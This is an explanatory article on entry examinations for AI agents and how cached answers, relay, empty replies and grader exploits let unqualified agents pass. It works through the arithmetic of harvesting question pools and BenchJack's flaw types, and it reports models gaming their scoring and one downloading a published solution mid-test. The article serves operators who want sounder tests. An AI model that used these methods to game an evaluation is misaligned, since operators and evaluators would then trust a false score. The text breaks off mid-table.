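# Entry examinations for AI agents and the problem of cached answers

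## What are entry examinations for AI agents, and what are they meant to show?

An entry examination for AI agents is a test that an agent must pass before a platform lets it list services, call an API (the interface through which programs use a service), post messages or take on work. An agent here is a program built on an AI model that takes actions over several steps, such as making web requests or calling other software. The operator is the platform that sets the examination and decides on admission. Universities and licensing boards have long examined people for much the same purpose. With agents, as with people, a candidate can pass by remembering answers if the questions leak or repeat. The problem is worse with software because a program can store any number of answers, recall them perfectly and copy them to other programs.

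### Kaggle's Standardized Agent Exams

Kaggle, the Google-owned site best known for machine-learning competitions, launched a test of this general kind, the Standardized Agent Exams, in 2026. The owner pastes a one-line prompt into the agent, which does the rest over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. The exams don't require a Kaggle account.

The agent first sends a request to register, giving its name, the model it runs on and the framework around that model, and receives an identity number and a secret key. A second request starts the exam. Kaggle then sends all 16 questions together and allows 30 minutes. The agent returns its answers in one request, each as short text. Kaggle marks missing answers as wrong, and sometimes also marks down correct answers that are in the wrong format. The reply contains a score out of 16, a pass or fail, and a certificate number, and Kaggle keeps a public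 leaderboard. The sample questions in the documentation ask how many r's there are in "strawberry" and what the capital of France is, and the sample candidate passes with 14 out of 16. The real questions are probably harder. Kaggle has not published the pass mark.

The instructions were in circulation by 1 April 2026, the date of an automated security scan (agentskill.sh, *kaggle-standardized-agent-exam*, 2026). *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (Kang and Aaron, 2026), a conference talk by a product manager and an engineer at Kaggle, presented the exams as a very experimental first version, one week old. More than 500 agents had already taken them, with hardly any promotion. The number of distinct agents could be lower if Kaggle counted identities, because an agent that registers again gets a new identity and its earlier submissions stay under the old one.

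According to the talk, after the Kaggle team announced the exams on Moltbook, agents there began to post their results, and a preparation course appeared. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, describes Moltbook as a Reddit-style social platform for AI agents only, launched in late January 2026. Kang mentioned the course as a curiosity and did not describe its contents. Teaching agents to read the format instructions would do no harm and might make the scores more accurate, but a course that listed questions with their answers would start to give agents a way around the exam.

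How useful such a list would be depends on whether the questions repeat between sittings, which Kaggle has not made public. The re-registration rule also matters, because one agent's record may not include all of its owner's attempts.

Kaggle issues scores but does not control admission to anything, so its exam would become an entry examination only if some operator required the certificate and turned away agents without one. Kang built the exam because research labs and large companies test their agents with professional tools, while most people who run a personal agent such as OpenClaw send it out untested. He floated the idea of safety-focused exams as a quick baseline before an agent gets to run its owner's inbox or Amazon account. AI Engineer's *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (2026), the conference's edited write-up, describes this as a proposed direction, not an established guarantee.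 In Kang's example, the agent's owner is also the person who would act on the result, so an owner who cheated would mislead only himself, whereas an applicant to a marketplace has something to gain from cheating.

An agent test may be called an entrance exam without admitting the agent to anything. Clawvard's "entrance exam" has 16 questions, two in each of eight subjects that range from reasoning and memory to "EQ". At the end, the agent receives a letter grade, a percentile and a registration link for its human owner, who must create a customer account to see the detailed scores. The instructions include the exact message, in Chinese, that the agent should use to invite its owner to sign up.

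### An agent, a competent agent, a trustworthy agent

An operator that wants a gate may want to find out at least three separate things about an applicant. People tend to conflate them because one test result is used for all of them.

An entry examination may be meant to show that the applicant is an agent at all, and not a person or a simple script. Moltbook, for example, is premised on people posting only through an AI assistant. Zhang and colleagues watched it grow from 149 to 27,269 agents within days. But the assistants reach Moltbook through an API, and a person can type an API request by hand or write a ten-line script that sends a thousand of them. To keep such applicants out, a test has to set a task that a language model can do in seconds, that a person finds slow and tedious, and that an ordinary script cannot do. Passing is some evidence that a language model took part at that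 moment, but almost none that the applicant can reconcile a set of invoices, because a test easy enough to admit every real agent also admits the weak ones.

In a marketplace, what matters more is competence, meaning how reliably the agent completes the kind of work it is admitted for. *Agent Exchange* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an auction platform on which teams of agents bid for jobs. In its example, three teams compete to arrange an urgent business trip to Beijing on a budget of $3,000, and each bid states a price and a success rate of 85%, 90% or 95%. A buyer who chooses partly on those rates needs some reason to believe them, since bidders have an incentive to inflate them. Yang and colleagues therefore want a payment scheme under which agents gain nothing by misrepresenting what they can do.

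They also doubt that a one-off credential would be enough. They argue that credentials or a fixed portfolio can often certify what a human worker can do, but an agent's abilities shift with updates, feedback and the tasks it has met. So they propose a running profile, written *C*ᵢ(*t*) for agent *i* at time *t*, which combines built-in features such as the tools the agent can use with measured ones such as its success rate and response times. Any of these may change. An entry examination measures the profile once, at the time of the sitting. The result is even less informative if the owner then runs a different model from the one that sat the examination, which is called model substitution.

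A score describes a model together with the software and settings around it. Kang described a benchmark that Kaggle had published with one AI lab. A competing lab disliked the result, ran the same benchmark itself and reported much better numbers, because it had switched on compaction, a feature of its own API that condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working. Kaggle had left compaction off for every model. Neither result was wrong. An operator that admits an agent based on its score is therefore relying on the model, software and settings all staying the same.

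A competence score also doesn't show that the test-taker is an agent. Kaggle receives only 16 short strings at the end of a sitting. A person who read the questions and typed the answers into the request within half an hour would get the same certificate as a program that worked them out. So would a weak agent that sent the questions to a stronger one and returned its answers as its own, which is known as relay. In that case the applicant is an agent and a language model did solve the problems, but the competence belongs to a system that the operator is not admitting.

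Entry examinations are also meant to show trustworthiness, which is how reliably the agent acts honestly and within its permissions, including when nobody is testing it. Competence is poor evidence of this, even when nobody involved has bad intent. In a joint evaluation by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and web automation. The requests were ordinary, and no attacker tried to trick the agents. Singapore AISI, the Singaporean institute, concluded that agents may complete a task and still mishandle the data, so correct results alone are not enough to judge whether an agent is safe. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often this will happen on an operator's own platform, but they show that a grader who looks only at the finished work can miss the failure entirely. For example,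 a support ticket looks just as well resolved when the agent has passed on a customer's details along the way.

An operator might respond by adding safety questions to the examination, and Kaggle seems to have done some of this already. Its notes on answer format tell agents to enter a null value in fields they refuse to fill and to select the safe option, so presumably a few of the 16 questions test for refusals. But such questions measure whether an agent can recognise the safe answer, which is itself a kind of competence, and here the instructions give a hint. The same agent may act differently when it has access to an inbox and no examiner is present. Safe behaviour doesn't show competence at the work either, since an agent can be scrupulous about its permissions and still do the work badly.

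### Items, pools and lookup tables

An item is one question or task in an examination. The four methods that follow differ mostly in where their items come from, and one of them uses no items.

With a static pool, the operator fixes a set of items in advance and draws each examination from it. One example is the final project of a course on agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The pool is 20 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. Each examination uses the whole pool, so every candidate gets the same questions. Hugging Face's *Hands-On*, the page that explains the procedure, lists one web request that fetches all the questions and another that submits the answers, which a program then compares with the correct ones, character for character. According to Hugging Face's *Agents Course documentation*, the pass mark is 30%,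 or six correct answers, and a student whose agent reaches it earns a certificate.

Kang described a trade-off in setting a pass mark for the Kaggle exams. If the test is too hard or too long, agents start it and never finish, and if it is too easy, the result carries little information. Hugging Face considered 30% a fair target for students building a first agent. However, a low pass mark also means that a candidate who cheats needs only a few stolen answers to pass.

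Students in the Hugging Face course can get the correct answers without stealing them. A commenter in the course forum thread *Agent Course final project* points out that the scoring program reads the answers from the "Final answer" field of the GAIA dataset, which students can load on their own machines. The commenter recommends doing this to find out which questions an agent gets wrong, but the same file can also serve as a lookup table, a store of question and answer pairs that returns an answer without working it out. *Agent Evaluation Runner*, a program hosted on Hugging Face for this test, works this way. It searches a file of question and answer pairs for each question it receives and returns "unknown" when it finds no match. It has no other configured behaviour, so with a complete file it should answer all 20 questions, but it could not answer any question outside the file.

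If such a program earned the certificate, it would be a false pass, meaning that the test admitted an agent without the quality it is meant to show. Whether a pass is false depends on the test's purpose. A weak agent that relays its questions to a strong one is a false pass on a test of competence, but a true pass on a test of whether the applicant is an agent. In fairness to Hugging Face, the stakes of this test are very low. The certificate goes to a student and doesn't give an agent access to a marketplace, and the organisers say openly that the leaderboard is meant for fun and that people can submit scores without full verification.

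When an operator keeps its answers private, cheats have to build their own table of answers. One examinee, or several working together, can collect questions over many sittings and find the answers later. This is called harvesting, and it works only if the exam reuses questions. Clawvard's sample exchange has question numbers such as "und-01", "und-15" and "exe-10", which suggest a numbered question bank, though its makers do not confirm this. They allow retakes and do not enforce the suggested two minutes per question.

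### Three alternatives to a fixed pool

Operators can avoid reusing items by producing a new one for each sitting from a template, a program or a model. Two platforms use such generated items, Moltbook in the challenge it sets an agent that wants to post and Browser Use in its sign-up test for agents.

An interactive probe runs for several rounds, and later steps depend on what the examinee did earlier, so there is no complete list of questions to copy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, held in July and August 2025, is an example, although it is a benchmark rather than an entry examination. Teams entered agents in three private games, which the agents had to explore and learn as they played. Having several rounds does not by itself make a test interactive. Clawvard delivers its 16 questions in eight batches and requires the agent to return a code from each batch before it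 gets the next. The codes keep the batches in order, but nothing in the published instructions makes later questions depend on earlier answers, so the test appears to be an ordinary questionnaire delivered in parts.

The remaining method, capability attestation, uses a signed statement instead of questions. The agent's provider or a third party states what the agent can do or what it runs on, and the operator checks the statement and decides whether to believe the signer. Infinite, a research network for agents, requests capability proofs from applicants in an attempt to replace a test with evidence of ability. Kaggle's certificate number could come to serve a similar purpose if other platforms agreed to accept it, but they would also inherit any flaws in Kaggle's exam. The model name that an agent enters when it registers with Kaggle is much weaker evidence, because only the applicant vouches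 for it. Kaggle asks for the actual identifier and describes no check. Aaron, the engineer in the Kaggle talk, had met the same problem while running models against each other at games. He said that an endpoint operated by somebody else does not always truthfully report which model is answering.

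## How does a lookup table pass an examination, and how large must it be?

Harvesting a fixed pool of questions takes surprisingly few sittings, and the number is easy to calculate.

### Building the table

Collecting the questions is the easy part. An examinee has to receive a question to answer it, so it can also save a copy. Someone could start Kaggle's exam, copy the questions, let the time run out, and repeat this unless Kaggle limits how often a person can start.

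The answers can come from one capable examinee, such as a strong model or a person with a search engine, who works through the saved questions afterwards with no time limit and has to solve each only once. They can also come from the operator's own marking. An operator that marks each answer separately quickly reveals its answer key. Kaggle returns only a total, but it counts unanswered questions as wrong, so an examinee could fill in one answer, leave fifteen blank, and see from a score of 1 or 0 whether that answer was right. This takes a whole sitting per guess. Submitting a strong model's best answers to every question is more efficient. A score of 16 confirms all of them, and a model that is right nine times in ten would score 16 in nearly a fifth of its sittings. Lower scores also help if items recur in different combinations, because the harvester can work out which answers must be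 wrong for all the totals to fit.

If each question and its answer total 500 characters, a lookup table for a 200-item examination takes up about 100 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. To answer a question, the program finds the same text in the table and returns the stored answer. If the operator shuffles the options or changes a few words, the program can use the closest match instead, but it will then be wrong whenever a small change, such as an added "not", alters the answer.

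Finally, the harvester can share the file with any number of other agents. Agents can also divide up the harvesting, since twenty agents that each take the examination once see as much of the pool, on average, as one agent that takes it twenty times. A limit on retakes per agent therefore does little to prevent harvesting if new identities are easy to create.

Developers of exams for people anticipated this problem. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, which draws on court documents, reports that two test developers at ETS, the organisation behind the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, worried that examinees might each memorise part of the question pool and combine what they remembered. They wrote this a year before ETS introduced a computerised GRE in November 1993. ETS then used a single question pool until September 1994.

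### How many sittings it takes

Suppose a pool has *M* items and the operator draws *k* of them at random for each sitting. A given item has a chance of *k*/*M* of appearing in one sitting, and so a chance of 1 − *k*/*M* of not appearing. It stays hidden through *n* independent sittings with probability (1 − *k*/*M*)ⁿ. On average, then, the harvesters will have seen this share of the pool:

share seen = 1 − (1 − *k*/*M*)ⁿ

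If each sitting draws 16 questions at random from a pool of 200, it shows 8% of the pool. After 20 sittings, a cheat can expect to have seen 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%, of the pool, and after 30 about 92%. The expected number of unseen items falls below one only after 64 sittings, but a cheat can usually pass without the last few items.

The chance of passing depends on how many of the next 16 questions are in the lookup table. If the share of questions seen is *s*, this number is closely approximated by a binomial distribution with 16 trials and probability *s*. The table below assumes that every stored answer is correct and that the program scores zero on any question it can't find.

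| Sittings harvested | Share of pool seen | Chance of 5 or more out of 16 | Chance of 12 or more | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 68% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 57% | 99% | 11% | 1% |
| 20 | 81% | nearly 100% | 83% | 40% |
| 30 | 92% | nearly 100% | 99% | 86% |

Five out of 16 is roughly the 30% that Hugging Face requires, Kaggle's sample candidate passes with 14, and 12 is just an illustration. A high pass mark helps only by making the harvesters sit the examination a few more times.

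These figures are for a program that can only look things up. A weak agent with a partial table is more dangerous. If the agent gets a fraction *a* of unfamiliar questions right, its overall accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. If *a* is one half and the pass mark is 12, the agent alone passes about 4% of the time, a table built from ten sittings passes about 11% on its own, and the two together pass about 74%.

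Leaks large enough for this do occur. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) analyses a real licensing test with 170 items and 1,624 test takers. The testing program believed that 64 of the items, or 38%, were compromised, and flagged 41 people as likely cheats. Neither count is certain, since investigators can miss both leaked items and cheats. A candidate who knew only those 64 answers would probably fail, but one who could also answer half of the other items would score about 69%, compared with 50% without the leak.

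The obvious response is to write more questions. With 2,000 items, each sitting shows only 0.8% of the pool, and harvesters need about 207 sittings to see 81% of it. Solving the formula for *n* shows why:

*n* = ln(1 − *s*) / ln(1 − *k*/*M*) ≈ (*M*/*k*) × ln(1/(1 − *s*))

For a given share *s*, the number of sittings grows only in proportion to *M*, so ten times as many items means about ten times as many sittings. The operator has to write and check 1,800 more questions, while the harvesters have to run a script another 187 times and answer the new questions once. The extra questions are not worth the operator's effort unless something discourages repeated sittings, such as a fee, a waiting period or a check on who owns the agent.

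The formula also assumes that all items are equally likely to come up. Adaptive tests break this assumption because they choose each question according to how the candidate has done so far, which favours some items. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared three ways of choosing items and found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially if the thieves sat the test early in the life of an item pool. The most vulnerable method picked the most informative item for each candidate, subject to a cap on how often any item appeared. Presumably thieves see the favoured items first, and later candidates meet the same ones.

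An operator could also split its items into several pools. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, worked out when several pools are safer than one, assuming random selection and widespread sharing of items. By the formula above, if ten pools of 200 are used one after another, harvesting 81% of each takes about 200 sittings in total, close to the 207 for a single pool of 2,000. The advantage is that each table becomes useless when its pool is retired. But twenty agents sitting at once could harvest a pool of 200 in half an hour, so the operator would have to change pools very quickly.

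### A table that holds a conversation

Philosophers have considered much larger lookup tables in an objection to the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought that if the machine did about as well as the person, that would be good evidence that it thinks. The objection is that a machine could do as well by looking up replies that somebody had written in advance.

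Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes how such a machine would work. A huge team of programmers goes through every conversation that two people could type in an hour and records those in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and sends back its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything typed so far and repeats the process. It could respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Pruss (2024) uses stored replies to argue that we can know in advance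 that some machine could pass Turing's test.

Block considers the objection that the machine would be impossibly big. He takes an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

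A table that can hold a conversation must be far larger than the 200 rows needed to pass an ordinary examination, because a good reply to "Why?" depends on what came before. The table needs a separate entry for each possible history, so every extra exchange multiplies its size. There are about 1.7 × 10²³ ways to draw an ordinary examination of 16 questions from a pool of 200, but the answer to each question is the same whatever the other fifteen are. The table therefore needs only one row per question, and adding a question to the pool adds one row.

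Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing about what the word "intelligence" means. That seems a fair reply in philosophy, but it is not much use to an operator, who only faces machines that people can build. Block also suggests a more practical version, which stores a modest number of conversations and uses tricks for everything else. It would only need to do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. This hybrid is much closer to what an operator should expect, and it resembles the weak agent with a partial table.

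### How long a conversation can the table survive?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a real test can rule it out. He borrows the interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party convinces another by answering random challenges, and the chance of being fooled shrinks with each round.

Suppose a judge chooses *k* questions at random from everything she could ask, and the examinee answers at least three quarters of them sensibly. An examinee that can answer less than half of all possible questions might do this by luck. Shieber shows that the chance of this is below about e^(−*k*/16), which is 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. For 16 questions, the bound is 37%, but the exact chance is much lower. An examinee that can answer half of all possible questions will answer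 12 or more of the 16 sensibly about 4% of the time.

Passing such a test therefore shows something about the questions the judge didn't ask, which affects how large a lookup table must be. A table that covers only the test's questions grows linearly with question length, but one that covers half of all possible questions grows exponentially.

Shieber then estimates the most a table could hold. He allows one bit for each of the smallest regions of space recognised in physics, across the whole visible universe, and gets about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he generously rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size could cover conversations containing up to log₂(10²⁰⁰), or roughly 670, bits of information. English is predictable enough that a character carries only about one bit, so the limit is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰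 times more than he estimated, the limit would be only about 800 words.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber adds that the machine must fetch its answers in time. A store as big as the universe is useless if the signal takes billions of years to arrive. This requirement lowers his limit from 37 seconds to about 27. For a store with a radius of one mile and a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

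Shieber says this argument doesn't prove that passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence. It answers only the objection about memorised answers, and some other objection might succeed. It also relies on conditions that a Turing test can meet but an entry examination often doesn't.

### Does an entry examination meet the conditions?

The questions have to be unpredictable. Shieber's judge can ask anything, so the examinee can't know the questions in advance. A question drawn from a pool of 200 carries at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of surprise, however long its text is, so a 300-word puzzle is no harder to look up than a one-line sum. The fixed set of 20 questions at Hugging Face carries no surprise for anyone who has seen it.

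The questions also have to stay secret until the examination. Shieber describes a "cooked demo", in which a judge asks only what she knows the program can handle. The conversation looks just as impressive to an onlooker, but it is no evidence of the program's general ability. An operator whose question pool has leaked is unknowingly running a cooked demo. Another platform can't tell from the transcript whether the questions were fresh, because it looks the same either way.

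The limit on storage doesn't rule out a 100-kilobyte file, but it matters once the questions are open enough. A one-terabyte disk holds about 8 × 10¹² bits, and log₂ of that is about 43. By Shieber's reckoning, a complete table on such a disk could handle about nine words of unrestricted English. So an applicant with ordinary hardware couldn't store answers to every possible question of even two or three sentences. An operator could exploit this limit only by drawing questions from that whole range rather than from a list.

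Finally, the examinee has to work without help. Block tells of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two judges in a Turing test. Each judge has a sensible conversation because each is talking to the other. Both are examples of relay, which needs almost no storage. Block contrasts his lookup-table machine with a two-way radio. The person at the other end of the radio hears each question before answering it, whereas the programmers who wrote the machine's replies never hear the questions, so fresh questions defeat only the programmers.

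Agent examinations are particularly exposed to relay because the agent runs on its owner's machine and needs an internet connection to receive the questions. Help may also come from a web page. NIST, the US standards agency, found that GPT-5 had downloaded a published solution during a cybersecurity test. Shieber's argument shows that a passing examinee isn't using a complete table, but not who or what worked out the answers.

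### Storing answers and computing them

A program may also pass by working out the answers in a very narrow way, rather than looking them up. Levesque explores this difference in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009) by imagining a person who can't add, alone in a room. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person uses a book to find each sum.

Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number, with ten billion sections in each chapter for the second number, and so on through all twenty. That makes 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, and the usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰, so nobody could make this book. A partial copy with 10²⁰ of the sums would contain the answer to a random list with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸⁰. By contrast, storing the answers to half of a 200-item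 pool covers about half of the next examination drawn from it.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet and begins with a ten-by-ten grid of the sums of single digits. One procedure uses the grid to add a digit to a three-digit number. Another repeats this down a column of twenty digits, and the last works through the columns from right to left, writing down one digit each time and carrying the rest. A person can follow the procedures without knowing that these are sums. But Levesque says that someone who learns the pamphlet has learned to add, and I think most readers will agree.

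Both books contain a table, so the table itself can't be the difference. Levesque also describes a Book C, which relies on a device that stores the sums of all 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers. The person uses it to add up the list one number at a time. Levesque counts this as real addition too, in a number system with ten billion digits instead of ten. The difference is whether the method extends to new cases. With small changes, Books B and C can handle longer lists, while Book A has no entry for a list of twenty-one numbers. The online parable *Artificial Addition* mocks the opposite idea by depicting experts who expect a machine to start really adding once they have stored enough arithmetical facts.

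One way to tell stored answers from computed ones is to change the question slightly. A lookup table may contain the answer to Kaggle's sample question about the r's in "strawberry" but have no answer for "blueberry", whereas one line of code can count any letter in any word. By Levesque's standard, that line of code really can count letters. Adding 10,000 more letter-counting questions would add 10,000 rows to the table but require no change to the program, which is so small that no storage limit will rule it out. The program is still a false pass if the operator is using the question as a sign that an agent can follow instructions or handle a customer's invoices.

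## Why do empty or constant answers sometimes pass?

The smallest lookup table has one row and gives the same reply to everything. That reply might be the word "no", a blank form or silence. Someone can build such a table without collecting any exam questions, so a larger or more secret question pool doesn't stop it. Null agents, which are programs that take no action and return nothing, have done surprisingly well on some respected benchmarks.

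### When the right outcome is no change

The benchmark τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and an online shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up and edits records in a database. A program then compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have produced, and for some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for particular information. The designers included requests the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. For those tasks, the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

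When the correct response to a task is to refuse a change, the database should stay as it was, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such a null agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks in τ-bench. An agent running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, passed only 35% of the airline tasks, so it must have failed some that the null agent passed, presumably by making changes it should have refused.

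Empty answers can pass even when the marking is careful. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) fed recorded runs back through τ-bench's own grader. A correct run scored 1, and the same run scored 0 after they corrupted one database entry. Yet an empty run passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks (about 4%). This is slightly below the earlier figure, perhaps because they counted only tasks that require neither a database change nor particular words in the reply.

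According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent should be able to complete a benchmark task only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should record a success only if the agent completed the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks against a checklist based on these conditions. Seven had flaws under the first condition, and seven had flaws under the second. The airline tasks fail the first condition because the null agent can pass without any knowledge of ticket rules.

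An operator can't just drop tasks that call for a refusal, because knowing when to refuse is part of the job. But an agent that stays silent doesn't explain the refusal to the customer, so the operator could require it to say which rule applies. The operator could also pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and award the point only if the agent handles both correctly, which a null agent never does. Safety tests that reward refusals need similar care.

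### When the grader checks form

Zhang and colleagues audited their own earlier benchmark, ComtradeBench, whose grader checks the wrong things. The agent has to collect pages of trade records from a mock service that returns errors and duplicates, then submit a clean set with a summary and a log. The grader checks, for example, whether the number of rows matches the number in the agent's summary, but it never compares the records with the true ones.

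The team gave this grader three submissions with equally tidy documentation. The correct records and a set of 2,345 invented records both scored 0.987 out of 1, and an empty file scored 0.648. In a related test, correct records with a contradictory summary lost about 0.4. An agent would therefore score higher by inventing data and describing it consistently than by collecting it properly and miscounting the rows.

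Grading that checks only the form of an answer seems to be rare. The team classified the graders of nine benchmarks, by running four and reading the code of the other five, and found only one of this type, ComtradeBench. ToolBench has a related weakness, because its AI judge has no correct answer to compare the work with. Most of the others check results against a known answer or final state.

More often, such answers pass only some of a test's tasks. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, Zhu and colleagues found that an AI judge accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A". On τ-bench, a reply containing the whole database would pass another 2% of the airline tasks, because the grader only checks whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply.

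In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an empty submission that received full marks on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long practical tasks. Its score fell from 1.00 to 0 when they checked that the submission was valid before marking it. They point out that a faulty grader can produce a misleading score even when the agent isn't trying to exploit it. An honest agent that crashes before writing anything could pass the same way, and its owner might never find out.

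### When the pass mark is too low

If a multiple-choice test has four options per question and spreads the correct answers evenly, an agent that always picks B scores 25%. If 60% of the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "no", an agent that always says no scores 60%. A pass mark is too low if an agent can reach it by always giving the same answer, even if the mark seems high.

An agent that gives empty or constant answers would probably fail Hugging Face's exam, which has a 30% pass mark, because the questions call for varied answers that must match exactly. The null agent would pass τ-bench's airline tasks if the pass mark were 35%. A blank submission to Kaggle should score zero, but an agent that entered null in every field might gain a few points on any questions that test for refusals.

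A constant reply can also pass a short examination by luck. Suppose an operator draws ten tasks from a large pool, where doing nothing solves 38% of the tasks, and sets the pass mark at five. The null agent averages 3.8 but still passes about 32% of the time. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is about 68%.

### Programs that attack the grading

A null agent collects only the marks that the grader gives by default, but a more active program can interfere with the grading or find the answers. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, reported an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, and 73% on OSWorld,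 which tests agents on desktop computer tasks.

The exploit agent probably obtained correct answers to GAIA, some of which are public, rather than getting wrong answers past the grader. When Zhang and colleagues later ran GAIA's own marking code, it passed all five of their correct answers and none of their five invented ones.

In May the Berkeley team followed up with BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to look for such weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool maps how a benchmark runs and marks its tasks, searches for flaws, and then builds a working exploit. The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run. The exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including OSWorld this time, without solving any tasks,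 and scored below 90% only on AgentBench.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws, which the team sorted into eight types. Five concern what the agent can reach or control:

- The agent and the grader share a computer or a process.
- The answers are within the agent's reach.
- The grader runs text that the agent supplied as if it were code.
- The grader relies on a result that the agent could have altered.
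- The agent has permissions that its task doesn't require.

The other three types of flaw concern the marking. Text matching may be too loose, an AI judge may follow instructions hidden in the answer, and the grading logic may have gaps. For example, if a grading program drops crashed tasks from the total, an agent that completes one task and crashes on nine would score 100%. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. A single flaw that affected every task, usually a shared computer or misplaced trust in a result, was often enough for a near-perfect score.

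The patches worked well only where the benchmark's original design was sound. A coding agent patched each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched for exploits again, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. It found ways around the patches in benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where the tested agent's code runs alongside the tests that grade it. Wang and colleagues conclude that such designs need changing, and that a patch can't restore a boundary the design lacks.

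They repeated the cycle on the four better-designed benchmarks. Within three rounds, the exploitable share fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but a stronger attacker might.

### How much of this applies to an entry examination?

These results all come from benchmarks, which researchers use to compare systems, not to decide whether to admit an agent. The percentages are specific to the tasks tested, so a null agent would not necessarily score 38% on others.

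Many of the worst flaws also require the agent and the grader to share a computer. An agent that sits Kaggle's exam over the internet normally has no access to the machine that marks it. The risk returns if an operator runs applicants inside its own test environment to make the examination more realistic. A grader that treats an answer as code is vulnerable even to a remote agent.

Weak marking carries over much more directly from benchmarks to entry examinations. An applicant can exploit loose text matching and credit for tidy formatting from anywhere. Benchmark designers usually publish their graders, which makes flaws easier to find, whereas an examination's operator can keep its grader private. But applicants have more to gain than researchers do, and those who can resit the examination can learn about the grader by trial and error.

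The owner needn't intend any of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gamed their scoring unprompted in more than 30% of runs, according to Wang and colleagues.

### The null-agent check

An operator can find many of these faults by running a program that does nothing through its own examination. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) made this a rule at the software company EPAM Systems after their own measurements misled them, as they report in *Beyond Leaderboards*. Their agent translates programs from one database system, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL. One metric compared the printed output of the original and the translation, and counted two empty outputs as a perfect match. The original printed nothing in 11 of the first 20 cases, so an empty translation got a perfect score on all 11. Empty translations scored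 higher than the real agent on every headline metric the team had published up to then.

Under their rule, a metric *f* is admissible as a headline score only if

*f*(*a*₀) + ε ≤ *f*(*a*_ref), with ε > 0

Here *a*₀ is the null agent, *a*_ref is a reference agent that can do the work, and ε is the smallest acceptable gap between their scores. The operator has to choose ε, which should be larger than the ordinary variation in scores between sittings. It also makes sense to try several constant replies, such as silence, a blank form and the most common answer, and to use the highest score as *f*(*a*₀).

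Wang and colleagues propose a stricter check that treats a task as flawed if a null agent scores above zero on it. This helps locate the problem, though a few unearned points may do no harm if the pass mark is well above them.

For an entry examination, the rule needs two additions. The pass mark must lie clearly above the null agent's score and below the reference agent's, because a gap between their scores is no use if both agents pass. The operator should also submit work that looks right but contains invented content. ComtradeBench, for example, passes the null-agent check with ε at 0.3, because its empty file scored 0.648 and its correct records 0.987, yet invented records score as well as real ones. Neither test would expose a program that tampers with the grader or one that has stored the correct answers.

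### A ten-item example

A marketplace might give customer-support agents a ten-item exam with a pass mark of six. The operator might then try a constant reply that changes no records and returns a neatly formatted report with "no" in every field.

| Type of item | Number | Constant reply earns, original marking | Constant reply earns, revised marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a permitted change to a record | 4 | 0 | 0 |
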